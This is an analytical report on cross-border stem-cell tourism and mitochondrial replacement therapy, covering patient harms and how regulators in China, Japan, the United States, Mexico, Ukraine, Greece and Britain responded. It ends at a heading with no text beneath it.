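Nobody counts the patients who cross borders for these treatments worldwide, so any ranking of host countries by patients is partly guesswork. Japan has the strongest case for ranking first, because South Korea has estimated how many of its people leave. Asia Business Daily's *Bio Companies Offering 'Stem Cell Treatment in Japan' May Be Acting Illegally* reports that a 2023 audit by the Korean health ministry put the number who go abroad for stem-cell treatment at 10,000 to 20,000 a year. A July 2025 story in the same publication put it at about 30,000. Even 10,000 a year is almost three times the number of patients the XCell-Center claimed to have treated in its first four years. BizHanKook's *Zero Treatment Plans Approved After 'Permitting' Advanced Regenerative Medicine* estimates that the trade costs Korea 200 billion won a year, at about 10 million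 won a patient.

Many of these patients have only part of their treatment abroad. A Korean hospital takes fat from the patient, a laboratory in Japan grows stem cells from it, and a Japanese clinic injects them. One company charges 45.1 million won for six treatments with stem cells and "anti-cancer immune cells". The Korean ministry said that paid brokering of patients might be illegal, but that Korean medical law did not cover what happened in Japan. No Korean health law covers the cells in transit either, and they travel as ordinary cargo. The companies send abroad only the steps they cannot legally do at home, much as Celltex kept its cells in Houston while its customers went to Mexico. Chronic pain and joint disease are common reasons to go, and by June 2026 Korea had begun opening legal routes to treatment for them, according to Asia Business Daily.

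Mexico is probably the main host country for Americans. *Businesses marketing purported stem cell treatments and exosome therapies for COVID-19* found 60 clinics selling such products for COVID-19 during the pandemic. Mexico had 22 of them, and the United States, which has well over twice Mexico's population, had 24.

Panama is a smaller host, with six businesses that advertise treatments for conditions including autism, multiple sclerosis, spinal injuries, infertility and ageing. All six sell travel packages, with extras such as flights, hotels and tours. Panama tightened its rules in 2018, but Solis and colleagues found that the ministry had not acted on any of six formal notifications about the advertising. India also still draws patients from richer countries, according to *The Indian regulatory framework and the surge of unproven stem cell therapies*.

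### What has gone wrong for patients

Injections into the spine have caused some of the worst injuries. KQED described a 66-year-old man who went abroad for treatment after a stroke and then began losing the ability to walk. Doctors found a bloody mass of tissue growing in his spinal cord. *Mesenchymal stem cells and the central nervous system* describes what seems to be the same case, with injections in China, Argentina and Mexico. It also describes a 74-year-old who went to a Russian clinic for chronic fatigue and developed weak legs and an abnormal growth of cells around the spinal cord.

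Other harms affect the whole body. Večerić-Haler, Borštnar and colleagues (2021), in *Multiorgan failure with fatal outcome after stem cell tourism*, describe a 48-year-old who died after developing skin ulcers, hepatitis and heart disease following an unproven treatment. They note that doctors have documented only a few cases in which the link between such treatments and the harm is beyond doubt.

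It is still uncertain whether treatment caused the most prominent recent death. In March 2026 a South Korean woman in her sixties went to a Tokyo clinic for chronic pain, deteriorated during an infusion of her own cultured cells and died. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Woman in Her 60s Dies During Treatment* reports that Japan suspended the clinic's treatments, the second time in less than a year that it had issued such an emergency order after a death. The company behind the programme blamed a fall that had broken her neck.

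Nobody knows how often such disasters happen. The XCell-Center had five known disasters among about 3,500 patients, or one in 700, but that rate relies on the clinic's own patient count and assumes journalists found every case. The risk was surely much higher for the few patients who had injections into the brain. Panama's injury-reporting system has recorded no complaints, but that is poor evidence of safety because patients who fall ill after flying home will usually see a doctor in another country.

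Some patients lose only money. In a comment under an English translation of Kutter's article, a South African grandparent described selling a house to take a disabled grandson to the XCell-Center. In April 2011, the day before they were due to fly, the clinic called to say that the government had stopped all treatment.

### Why patients go anyway

Holly Huber, a Californian with multiple sclerosis, had spent $300,000 on treatments in the United States with little result. She then paid $30,000 for stem-cell treatment in Costa Rica and began to feel her feet again three weeks later. "I didn't have anything to lose," she said in Fox News' *Costa Rica Puts Brakes on Popular Stem Cell Tourism*.

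For some patients this is a serious argument. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, typically kills within three to five years of diagnosis, so a patient could easily die before a trial finished. Adults are allowed to take many other risks with their bodies and savings. Patients of the Costa Rican clinic told the country's Supreme Court that they had a constitutional right to the treatment. Fabio Solano, a doctor who defended it, pointed out that the pioneers of organ transplants had not waited for clinical trials either.

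But doctors can tell directly whether a transplanted heart is beating, while a patient with a nerve disease can have good months without any treatment. The XCell-Center reported improvement in half of a sample of 32 ALS patients. The independent group ALSUntangled followed up three of the center's patients, found a benefit in one, and thought the reported gains were very likely a placebo effect. Patients like Huber may really feel better but mistakenly credit the treatment.

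The argument from desperation also applies to less of the market than the clinics' publicity suggests, because many clinics offer treatments for problems such as sore knees or wrinkles, and people with those problems still have a good deal to lose. Of the American businesses that Turner found, 85% offered to treat pain and only 9% neurological disease. Rasko's team found that 47% of websites worldwide promoted stem cells for skin care or anti-ageing.

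## What regulators did about stem-cell clinics

Germany and Costa Rica each lost one prominent stem-cell business. China had around 100 stem-cell companies in 2009, according to an estimate in Cyranoski's *Stem-Cell Rules Go Unheeded*, so its health ministry needed rules that covered all of them.

### China's paper rules

In May 2009 the ministry classed stem-cell treatments as high-risk technologies, which hospitals could use only with approval from a technical audit board. The category held 19 technologies, including gene therapy and cloning therapy, according to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026). The measures covered treatment but not clinical research, and many hospitals sold patients therapies that were still at the research stage.

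By early 2012 the boards had approved no stem-cell treatments, but the clinics were selling them. That January the ministry told clinics to register their work, the source of their cells and their ethical procedures. It asked local health authorities to stop any unapproved treatment, called for a halt to new trials and said that patients in existing trials should not pay.

Three months later, a ministry spokesman told the journal Nature that no clinics had registered. Cyranoski found clinics advertising openly. WA Optimum Health Care in Shanghai quoted 250,000 renminbi (about $40,000) for two injections to treat autism, and Tong Yuan Stem Cell in Changchun claimed more than 10,000 patients. The clinics knew about the rules and thought they were necessary for other, unsafe clinics. One company said it had stopped treating patients, and another expected to stop.

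Nobody registered, and clinics had little reason to. Registering would have revealed an illegal business to the ministry, and a clinic lost nothing by keeping quiet unless a local official came to check. The researcher Joy Zhang gives another reason in a summary published by EuroStemCell. Chinese regulators had relied on controls such as deciding which laboratories received national funding, and these had little effect on companies that funded themselves. An estimated 200 hospitals continued to charge for unapproved treatments.

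In 2015 China's government repealed the 2009 measures and issued new rules for stem-cell research. BioEdge's *Scepticism greets new stem-cell regulations in China* reports that these treated all stem-cell procedures except bone marrow transplants as experimental. Only authorised hospitals could perform them, and they could not advertise or charge for them. But the health commission's 2018 rules for medical technologies explicitly excluded cell therapy, so the rules were much clearer for hospitals studying stem cells than for companies selling them.

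### China raises the price of getting caught

The *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), issued by China's State Council as Order 818, took effect on May 1, 2026. Only top-tier hospitals may run clinical research on new cell treatments, and they may not charge participants. A hospital or clinic that gives patients an unapproved treatment forfeits the income from it and pays a fine. If that income is at least 1 million yuan, the fine is five to ten times the income.

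A clinic that had earned 2 million yuan this way would therefore lose the 2 million and owe another 10 to 20 million. Before costs, it could expect to gain money only if its chance of punishment were below one in six at the lower fine, or one in eleven at the higher. The order also rewards people who report violations, which should help because local health departments still do most of the enforcement, as they did in 2012.

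A month after the order took effect, Niu (牛, 2026) went back to ten companies that the magazine China News Weekly had visited undercover the year before, and reported in *几十万元的“不老针”，谁在打？* that four still offered paid anti-ageing infusions. A company in Shandong said it now took only regular customers, so some of the other six may simply have turned away a stranger. But an investor in the field saw business shrinking at clinics that broke the rules, and many companies were selling their incubators and centrifuges. This is the first good sign that any Chinese rule has reduced the trade.

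The remaining sellers have raised their prices, to between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan per infusion at the companies Niu investigated. Several now sell healthy customers China's only approved stem-cell drug, which regulators licensed for a serious complication of transplants. One offers to inject it into the head to improve memory. Some customers are looking abroad. An agent reported many more inquiries about anti-ageing treatment in Japan since May 1, and had just sold one client 20 infusions for more than 1 million yuan.

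In July 2026 a spokesman for China's National Health Commission warned that beauty salons, wellness centres and cell companies could not offer stem-cell treatment, and that nobody could charge for unapproved treatments (Li [李], 2026, *国家卫健委：美容院、养生馆等不得开展干细胞治疗*). He had to repeat this, which suggests that such businesses were still treating people.

China has also opened legal routes for new treatments. Under Order 818, a hospital can charge for a new treatment once the health commission approves it, without the usual drug registration, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). *The global regulatory landscape of stem cell medical aesthetics* reports that local approvals in a medical-tourism zone on the island of Hainan now take three days instead of three years. The treatments it lists there include cells or exosomes for skin regeneration. In three days, reviewers can check a clinic's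 paperwork but can hardly determine whether the treatment works.

### Japan makes the clinics legal

Japan began by creating legal routes for stem-cell treatments. Two laws took effect on November 25, 2014, according to its medicines regulator, PMDA (2026). One covers products that companies sell to hospitals, and the other covers treatments that doctors provide themselves.

Under the first law, a company can get a *conditional approval* for a cell product by showing that it is safe and has a reasonable chance of working. The company then collects data from patients for a fixed period, after which the regulator decides whether to approve the product fully, as *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* describes. HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for a failing heart, received such an approval in 2015 and left the market in 2024 because it had not proved effective.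 Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, warn that public insurance may pay for expensive treatments of unclear value in the meantime. That is a real cost, and nearly nine years is a long time to find out whether a product works, but the law did require the company to produce the evidence on which HeartSheet was judged.

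The second law, the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine, has no such deadline. A clinic writes a treatment plan, has a government-certified committee screen it and submits it to the health ministry. It can then charge patients indefinitely without showing that the treatment works. The Act sorts treatments into three risk classes, as *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* explains:

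- Class I includes genetically modified cells, animal cells and stem cells from donors.
- Class II includes the patient's own stem cells after a laboratory has multiplied them, and cells used for a different job from the one they had in the body.
- Class III covers barely processed cells doing their original job.

Class II includes much of what stem-cell clinics sell. The United States would generally require a drug licence for those treatments, while a Japanese clinic needs only a plan that passes the committee. This is largely why Korean companies send their customers' cells to Japan.

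Five years after the laws took effect, hundreds of Japanese clinics offered more than 3,700 treatments, and many foreign companies had moved in, according to an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Foreign patients are attractive customers because, as Stanford Law School's *Medical Tourism into Japan* (2025) points out, national insurance does not cover them, so clinics can set their own prices.

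*Japanese regulations on regenerative medicine are failing patients* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reported criticism of the Act from Kyoto University. An amendment that took effect in May 2025 extended the Act to some gene therapies and tightened supervision of the committees, but it did not require clinics to prove that their treatments work.

The Act gives the ministry a list of clinics and the power to stop them, but the ministry has mostly used that power after something went wrong. *Japanese stem cell clinic oversight*, a blog post about an order against a clinic in Fukuoka, noted that Japanese regulators rarely acted. They have acted more often since August 2025, when a patient in Tokyo died during an infusion of stem cells from fat. By April 2026, other Tokyo clinics had also had deaths or had used drugs not listed in their plans, according to Adnkronos' *Deaths, Violations Occur in Patient-Paid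 Regenerative Care* (2026).

Inspectors found that Ginza Phoenix Clinic had added substances that cause reactions such as fever to its cell treatments, so that patients would feel the cells working. An official at the clinic admitted this, according to Adnkronos' *Regenerative Medicine Clinic in Tokyo Gets Biz Improvement Order*. The clinic had also failed to report infections to its committee. On November 19, 2026, Japan's health ministry suspended an immune-cell treatment for advanced cancer at another Tokyo clinic. Several patients had fallen seriously ill, and the clinic had not told the government, according to 日本時事新聞's *がん免疫細胞療法で重篤な疾病、厚労省が千代田区のクリニックに一時停止を命令* (2026). Japan's safety law has the same weakness as China's register because it relies on clinics to report serious harm to their own patients.

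### When American law treats cells as a drug

In the United States, what a clinic must prove depends on what it does to the cells. Under the FDA's tissue rules, it can use human cells without a drug licence if it meets four conditions:

- It processes the cells only minimally.
- It uses them for the same basic function they had in the donor.
- It does not combine them with anything except a few permitted substances, such as water or preservatives.
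- If the cells affect the whole body or work by being alive, they come from the patient or a close relative, with a separate allowance for reproductive use.

If the clinic fails any of these conditions, the cells generally count as a drug. A separate exception covers a surgeon who removes tissue from a patient and returns it in the same operation. Many clinics that take fat from patients and inject the cells on the same day relied on that exception.

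In May 2018 the FDA sued two stem-cell businesses, one on each coast. US Stem Cell Clinic in Florida was the more notorious, because three women had lost much or all of their sight after injections into their eyes at a clinic tied to its parent company. In June 2019 a federal judge held that US Stem Cell Clinic had adulterated and misbranded a drug, as Science 2.0's *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug* (2019) reported. Despite the word "guilty" in that title, the case was civil, and the penalty was an order to stop. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. It reasoned that the clinic took out fat but put back something else, and that it promoted the cells for diseases unrelated to what fat does in the body.

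In August 2022 a federal judge ruled for California Stem Cell Treatment Center, which had a network of affiliated clinics, accepting that it was performing surgery, not making a drug. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024, more than six years after the FDA had sued. The two appeal rulings settled most of the legal question in their regions, but the FDA still has to find and pursue other clinics that ignore them.

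An earlier court win for the FDA had led a company to move part of its business abroad. Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, multiplied patients' bone marrow cells in a laboratory before injecting them. After an appeals court ruled in 2014 that these cells were a drug, Americans could get that procedure in the Cayman Islands, while the company's doctors offered same-day injections in the United States.

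Most clinics had less reason to leave. In November 2017 the FDA gave businesses three years to comply, later extended to May 2021, and said it would focus on the most dangerous products. That grace period covered more than half of the five years in which Turner's count of American clinics grew almost fivefold. There seems to be no comparable national count after March 2021, so nobody knows whether the rulings have reduced the number of clinics. The FDA still sends warnings. FDA's *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), a letter sent in August, warned a business in Scottsdale, Arizona, about unapproved drugs and unlicensed biological products.

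### States that permit what the FDA does not

Some states have since moved in the opposite direction. Texas was early, with a 2017 law that let people with terminal or severe chronic illnesses receive stem cells still in clinical trials. A second Texas law, in 2023, widened access to other experimental treatments for severe chronic disease. Montana went further in 2023 by letting anyone, sick or healthy, obtain drugs that had completed the first phase of human trials, and in 2025 it agreed to license centres that sell them. First-phase trials are typically small and mainly test safety, so most of these drugs would still fail later trials.

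Utah's 2024 law lets health professionals provide stem-cell treatments that the FDA has not approved if they tell patients this and obtain their consent. Florida has allowed doctors to do the same since July 2025, but only for orthopaedics, wound care and pain. In Florida, the cells must come from an accredited facility and not from an abortion.

These laws protect doctors from state medical boards, but federal drug law still applies. A clinic in Miami could follow Florida's rules and still receive a warning letter from the FDA. Its risk depends largely on how willing the FDA is to confront a state government.

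The laws will probably bring only part of the trade back to the United States. Florida's covers sore joints, which are a large share of the market, and some patients who now fly to Mexico or the Cayman Islands for knee treatment may stay. But most Americans with sore knees could already find a clinic nearby. Patients with multiple sclerosis or autism have more reason to travel, and Florida's law does not cover those conditions. Montana's could, if a company has a suitable product and is willing to sell it there. Montana could also attract patients from states and countries with stricter rules. No one appears to have counted travellers before and after any of these laws.

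### Advertising rules and professional pressure

Clinics depend on advertising to find patients, so policing their ads is an obvious way to intervene. Chinese regulators pursued 1,666 cases of illegal medical advertising of all kinds in the first half of 2025, according to CMS's *China's SAMR Clarifies Rules for Identifying Disguised Medical Advertisement*. Fines and confiscations totaled 12.78 million yuan, or about 7,700 yuan a case. The cheapest stem-cell infusion Niu found costs more than that, so a clinic could treat the penalty as a marketing expense. After Order 818 increased the risk to sellers, they moved to livestreams, comment sections and private chat groups, where they will be harder for regulators to catch.

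Google announced in September 2019 that it would stop accepting advertisements for most stem-cell treatments. Eighteen months later, Turner was still finding clinics partly through Google. A ban on advertisements doesn't remove the clinics' own websites from search results, so patients who search for a cure will still find them.

Medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, which should be a stronger threat, but in the United States each state has its own board, and some do little. *Welcome to Georgia, where questionable therapies flourish with little oversight* (Robbins, Teegardin and Quinton, 2026) found hundreds of clinics in Georgia promoting expensive and sometimes dangerous treatments, not all of them involving stem cells, while regulators rarely acted. Punishing doctors who refer patients abroad is harder still, because many patients find the clinic online without asking for a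 referral. There is little evidence on how often any country disciplines doctors for such referrals or whether doing so discourages the practice.

Scientists have tried to deny the clinics respectability. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines against selling unproven treatments. Journals can refuse to publish studies that lack proper ethical review, but clinics that advertise with patients' stories don't need to publish. When WA Optimum Health Care listed the director of Peking University's stem-cell centre as an adviser, he denied being one and asked the company to remove his name. The company also claimed an alliance with Harvard Medical School, which knew nothing of it.

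Such denials help patients who check, but they have little effect on the clinics. Clinic doctors can earn a good living without other researchers' approval, unlike the scientists who could have cloned a baby.

### Wider access or stricter control

The best argument for wider access is that demand persists after a government bans the supply. He Qiyang, a former head of a Chinese anti-ageing society, told Niu that a total ban would only push the business underground, and asked whether a regulated route could bring it into the open. In Japan, patients at least go to clinics that the ministry knows about and can suspend.

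The evidence from China partly supports this, since some sellers hid and some customers turned to Japan. But part of the business shrank, and the customers who gave up avoided the cost and risk of an unproven treatment, which matters more if they were already healthy. Legal routes can also create demand, because government permission reassures patients, as Germany's reputation for good medicine reassured the XCell-Center's customers. Japan's permission is almost no evidence that a treatment works.

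Access would be easier to defend if it produced evidence. A Japanese medical society has proposed that clinics collect data as they treat people, although doctors complain about the extra work (Suda [須田], 2026, *自由診療クリニックによる｢再生医療｣で相次ぐ死亡事故､学会が提唱する｢検証型診療｣は安全性やエビデンスの確保に有効か*). Data from paying patients would help reveal injuries, but without a comparison group they would be much weaker evidence of benefit.

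The obstacle to controlled trials is money. Zhou JingLi, chief neurologist at a Beijing clinic that charged 205,000 renminbi to treat autism, agreed in 2012 that such trials were necessary. "But," she asked Cyranoski, "who's going to pay?" Clinics with thousands of customers could probably have afforded a modest trial, but a negative result would have ruined their business. The time limit in Japan's conditional approvals gives companies a reason to test their treatments, because a company that cannot show a benefit loses the right to sell. A similar limit for clinics, perhaps with an exception for patients close to death, would preserve some early access without letting a clinic sell the same unproven injection for decades.

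## Mitochondrial replacement and the splitting of one procedure between countries

Unlike the stem-cell clinics, which moved whole businesses from one country to the next, the New York fertility doctor John Zhang moved only part of a procedure. In New York in 2015, his team made an embryo with DNA from three people. They sent it to Mexico and placed it in the womb of a patient from Jordan, who returned to New York to give birth.

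### How mitochondrial replacement works

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own DNA, separate from that in the nucleus. Palacios-González explains in *Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* that it makes up only about 0.1% of a cell's DNA, but faults in it can be fatal. They do the most damage in organs that use a lot of energy, such as the brain. A child gets practically all of its mitochondria from the egg, which holds 200,000 to 300,000 of them. A mother can therefore pass a fault to every child she has, and the father's healthy mitochondria can't make up for it.

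Some women have the fault in every copy of their mitochondrial DNA. Others have it in only some copies, and each egg gets a different share, so one child may be healthy and the next very ill. Doctors can often help the second group by testing several IVF embryos and choosing one with few faulty copies. Women whose copies are all faulty have no such embryo to choose. They can use a donor's egg, but then the child is not genetically theirs.

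Mitochondrial replacement preserves the genetic link and can be done in two main ways. In *spindle transfer*, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from the patient's unfertilised egg, puts them into a donor egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, and then fertilises that egg. In *pronuclear transfer*, the embryologist fertilises both eggs first. For some hours, the DNA from the egg and the DNA from the sperm stay in separate packets called pronuclei. The embryologist discards the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg and replaces them with those from the patient's. Pronuclear transfer therefore destroys a fertilised egg, which is illegal in some places where spindle transfer is not.

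Both techniques carry a few of the patient's mitochondria into the new egg, and these can multiply. For unknown reasons, the patient's mitochondrial DNA eventually replaced the donor's completely in about 20% of the stem-cell lines grown from such embryos, according to *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025).

### How a spending law became a ban

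In the late 1990s some American clinics injected a little of the contents of a donor's egg, including mitochondria, into the eggs of infertile women. *Segmented Innovation in the Legalization of Mitochondrial Transfer* calls this cruder technique cytoplasmic transfer. In 2001 the FDA told researchers that they needed its permission to continue, and American clinics stopped using the technique.

Getting that permission was difficult but possible until December 2015, when Congress added a condition, or *rider*, to the law that funds the FDA. The rider bars the agency from spending money to accept applications for trials in which researchers deliberately create or modify a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". Testing the technique on patients without an accepted application is illegal, so such research "cannot legally proceed in the United States", according to the FDA's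 *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*.

The funding limits on cloning did not affect Clonaid, but the rider also stops researchers who pay for their own work because it cuts off the regulator's money.

Congress seems to have been aiming at the editing of nuclear DNA, which the rider also blocks. Two months after it passed, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that trials of mitochondrial replacement would be ethical if doctors transferred only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The FDA could not act on that advice. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it in each year's spending law, which Congress has done for a decade, according to Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*.

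### Zhang's divided procedure

Zhang had already worked on the technique in China. In 2003 he and his colleagues reported a triplet pregnancy after pronuclear transfer in a woman whose earlier IVF embryos had stopped growing. None of the fetuses survived. China's health ministry quickly issued guidelines against using nuclear transfer to treat infertility (Johnson and Bowman, 2022, *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*), so China was no longer a possible host for the procedure.

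The Jordanian couple had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system, and four pregnancies to miscarriage. Zhang's team used spindle transfer to make and fertilise five eggs. The review *Three-parent babies* reports that four grew into embryos about five days old, only one of which had normal chromosomes. The team transferred that embryo at the Guadalajara branch of Zhang's clinic, New Hope Fertility Center. A boy was born on April 6, 2016, and less than 6% of his mitochondrial DNA came from his mother.

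New Scientist first reported the story that September and quoted Zhang as saying he went to Mexico because "there are no rules". His own paper revealed in April 2017 that he had made the embryo in New York. Until then, most people had assumed that he did everything in Mexico.

The obstacle at the time of the trip was the FDA's ordinary requirement that researchers get permission for a trial, not the rider, which some accounts give as the reason. BuzzFeed dated the procedure to the summer of 2015, which fits a birth the following April and is several months before the rider passed.

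Different laws applied at each step:

- **Making the embryo in New York.** The FDA regards an embryo altered in this way as both a drug and a biological product, because the laboratory does much more than minimally process the cells. The same rules later caught the American stem-cell clinics. Zhang had no permission for a trial, and no American ethics committee had approved the work, although one at his Mexican branch had.
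- **Sending it abroad.** Exporting an unlicensed biological drug requires an exemption. The FDA later found that none applied.
- **Transferring it in Mexico.** Palacios-González and the legal scholar María de Jesús Medina-Arellano first analysed the case as if the whole procedure had taken place there. Nine of the 32 Mexican states protect human life from fertilisation, which rules out pronuclear transfer but not spindle transfer. A federal regulation, Article 56, allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve sterility problems that have no other solution. The woman had already given birth to two children, so they concluded that Zhang's team had broken this rule.

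The legal scholar Tetsuya Ishii disagreed that she had no sterility problem. In *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, he also pointed out that a strict reading of Article 56 would bar the experiment for a woman whose children keep dying of a mitochondrial disease but still let clinics try it on infertile women, which might attract patients from abroad.

After learning that only the transfer had happened in Mexico, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano concluded that Mexican law did not apply to what Zhang had done. Splitting the procedure therefore protected him from Mexican law but not from US law, because he had carried out the forbidden step in the United States. He escaped punishment there because the FDA was slow and lenient. The Korean stem-cell companies that use Japanese clinics divide their work more carefully, carrying out only the legal steps in Korea.

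The case may also have harmed Mexican patients. Six days before the story broke, a committee of Mexico's lower house had approved a bill that would heavily restrict assisted reproduction and ban embryo research. Campaigners stopped it before a full vote, but Palacios-González feared that the publicity, which made Mexico look lawless, would help the bill's supporters revive it. In response to freedom of information requests, several Mexican health authorities said they had known nothing about the procedure. The federal health-risk commission said Zhang's team had consulted it, but the commission would not disclose its answer. It had authority over the clinic's premises but not over the treatments performed there.

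### Darwin Life and the FDA's letter

Zhang founded a company, Darwin Life, to sell the technique, mainly to older women who wanted to conceive. *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000*, an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, described this as a turn to the much larger fertility market.

On April 22, 2016, sixteen days after the birth, Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial. The agency declined because of the rider. Zhang had also promised that, until the FDA authorised a trial, Darwin Life would not use spindle transfer "again within the United States" to support procedures abroad. The FDA should have inferred from the word "again" that he had already done so once.

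The agency objected more than fifteen months later, after Zhang had published the details. In a letter dated August 4, 2017, the FDA (2017) told him that he had unlawfully exported the embryo and that his companies were still marketing the technique. On its website, Darwin Life advertised it as "the first proven treatment for certain genetic disorders" and a successful solution to age-related infertility. Zhang's published evidence was the birth of one healthy boy and the failed pregnancy in China.

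The FDA asked for a written account of how he would correct the violation and prevent another. It imposed no penalty, and Johnson and Bowman had found no further action when they wrote. The bioethicist Leigh Turner told Gizmodo that the company could continue only by moving to another country, a move he called "regulatory arbitrage".

The FDA's letter probably stopped Zhang from making more embryos by mitochondrial replacement in New York, but he stayed in the business through a foreign partner. His team joined the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv to form Darwin Life-Nadiya, which charged about $8,000 to Ukrainian patients and $15,000 to foreigners. This arrangement was legally safer than the old one because the forbidden step now took place outside the United States.

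### From preventing disease to treating infertility

The first child conceived by pronuclear transfer at the Kyiv clinic led by Valery Zukin, a girl, was born in January 2017. The clinic used the procedure because her mother was infertile, not to prevent a mitochondrial disease. At least eight more children followed.

The change of purpose makes commercial sense. Only about one baby in 5,000 is born with a mitochondrial DNA disease, and embryo testing or a donor egg can help many of the mothers. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain had received only 36 applications for mitochondrial replacement by 2025. At $15,000 each, those patients would have brought in $540,000 over about eight years. Infertile women are a far larger market, and many have already paid for several failed rounds of IVF.

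The medical case is weaker. Clinics argue that ageing eggs have worn-out mitochondria and that mitochondria from a young donor would rescue the eggs. But older eggs often fail because they have the wrong number of chromosomes, and replacement moves those same chromosomes into the donor's egg. The Kyiv team's preliminary results, reported in 2019, showed no benefit for older patients, which undercut Darwin Life's main sales claim. The team recommended against offering the treatment to these patients, even though its own clinic sold it.

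Johnson and Bowman found the clinic's legal position unclear. Ukraine's rules for fertility clinics did not mention the technique. A professional society had approved it, and the clinic said it also had the health ministry's permission through a local hospital. The bioethics commission of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences approved a trial in December 2018, nearly two years after the first birth. The commission told Johnson and Bowman that nobody could learn how the technique affects children's health without trying it on consenting patients. This is a fair argument for a carefully designed trial, but it does not justify charging patients for treatment before there are results.

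The Greek study was better organised. The Spanish company Embryotools ran it with the Institute of Life, a fertility clinic in Athens. Spain authorises four methods of assisted reproduction, and using any other requires a favourable report from a national commission and then permission from regional health authorities. Greece has a single national authority, which approved the trial under existing law in 2016. Embryotools therefore moved the work to Greece, where approval was easier, and said it would apply in Spain if the results were good.

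Costa-Borges, Nikitos, Späth and colleagues published the results in *First pilot study of maternal spindle transfer* (2023). They had recruited 25 infertile couples with no history of mitochondrial disease and at least three failed IVF cycles each. The women were 37 on average, according to slides by Costa-Borges, and the couples had 159 failed cycles between them. Six children were born. One co-author was Shoukhrat Mitalipov, the Oregon scientist who had grown stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. He could not legally have run such a trial in the United States.

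Six births after so many failures are encouraging, but the study had no control group. Some couples who have failed six times succeed with ordinary IVF on the seventh, and nobody knows how many of these 25 would have. The Ukrainian result is a reason to be sceptical, although it came from older women and a different technique.

### Which laws applied in each country

Johnson and Bowman compared how countries apply laws written for other purposes to new reproductive techniques, a practice they call *inherited regulation*. They mainly found that such techniques are seldom unregulated, though doctors like Zhang may think otherwise. The table shows their findings for mitochondrial replacement.

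| Country | Law that applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Drug and biologics law, plus the spending rider | No lawful trials |
| Mexico | Research rules on sterility, plus state laws protecting fertilised eggs | Could not reach an embryo made in New York |
| China | Ministry guidelines of 2003 | No nuclear transfer for infertility |
| Spain | A closed list of methods, with a slow route for new ones | Embryotools went to Greece |
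| Greece | Approval by the national fertility authority | A trial for infertility |
| Ukraine | General rules for clinics and medical research | Paid treatment, with a formal trial later |
| United Kingdom | Regulations written for the technique in 2015 | Treatment under licence, only to prevent disease |

The rules that apply to mitochondrial replacement depend largely on how a regulator classifies the embryo. The FDA classifies it as a drug. In late 2016 the European Commission took the view that mitochondrial replacement does not involve a medicinal product, so the European Union's ban on trials that alter the germ line did not apply. Greece and Spain have also ratified the Oviedo Convention, which forbids changes to the genome of a person's descendants. Lawyers disagree on whether "genome" in the treaty includes mitochondrial DNA.

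### The licensed route in Britain

Britain took the opposite approach and wrote rules for the technique before any British clinic used it. Under the 2015 regulations, a clinic needs both a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (the national fertility regulator) and separate approval for each patient. The clinic may treat only women at risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease. One clinic, in Newcastle, has a licence.

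The team took ten years to report results. By July 2025 the regulator had approved the procedure for 32 women, and the team had fertilised eggs from 22 of them for pronuclear transfer. Seven women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. Hyslop and colleagues offered the procedure only to women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. Of the 39 women who had testing instead, 16 became pregnant and 18 children were born.

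All eight children were healthy at birth. One later had muscle jerks that stopped without treatment, and another had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure had caused either problem, since IVF carries some risk of heart defects and the second child's mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. They now check every child's heart at three to six months. The oldest child was just over two, according to Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique*, so it is too early to judge long-term safety, but McFarland's team is monitoring the children. Zhang's team had planned to follow the boy until he was 18, but his parents declined further tests of his mitochondria unless the tests would benefit him.

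A standard blood test found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the British babies. In the other three, the faulty DNA made up 5%, 12% and 16% of their mitochondrial DNA. These children will probably stay well, because the Newcastle team generally avoids transferring embryos only when the level is above 30%, and symptoms become more likely above about 60%. But levels in the blood may differ from those in the heart or brain, and they may change as the children grow.

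One of the six Greek babies had 40–60% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA. Dagan Wells, who worked on that study, told Scientific American that his team had found mitochondria carried over from the mother in two of seven children. The mothers had no mitochondrial disease, so this was probably harmless to the children. In a family like the Jordanian couple's, 60% might be enough to make a child ill. The infertility trial therefore revealed an important risk in using the procedure to prevent disease, which Institute of Life's *Results from the first clinical pilot study using maternal spindle transfer* acknowledged.

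British regulation did not prevent work elsewhere. Newcastle got its licence only in 2017, after Zhang's patient had given birth. Its service is for women living in the United Kingdom, so it would not have helped a couple from Jordan. It also does not help infertile British women without mitochondrial disease, who still have a reason to go abroad.

### Clinics selling the technique now

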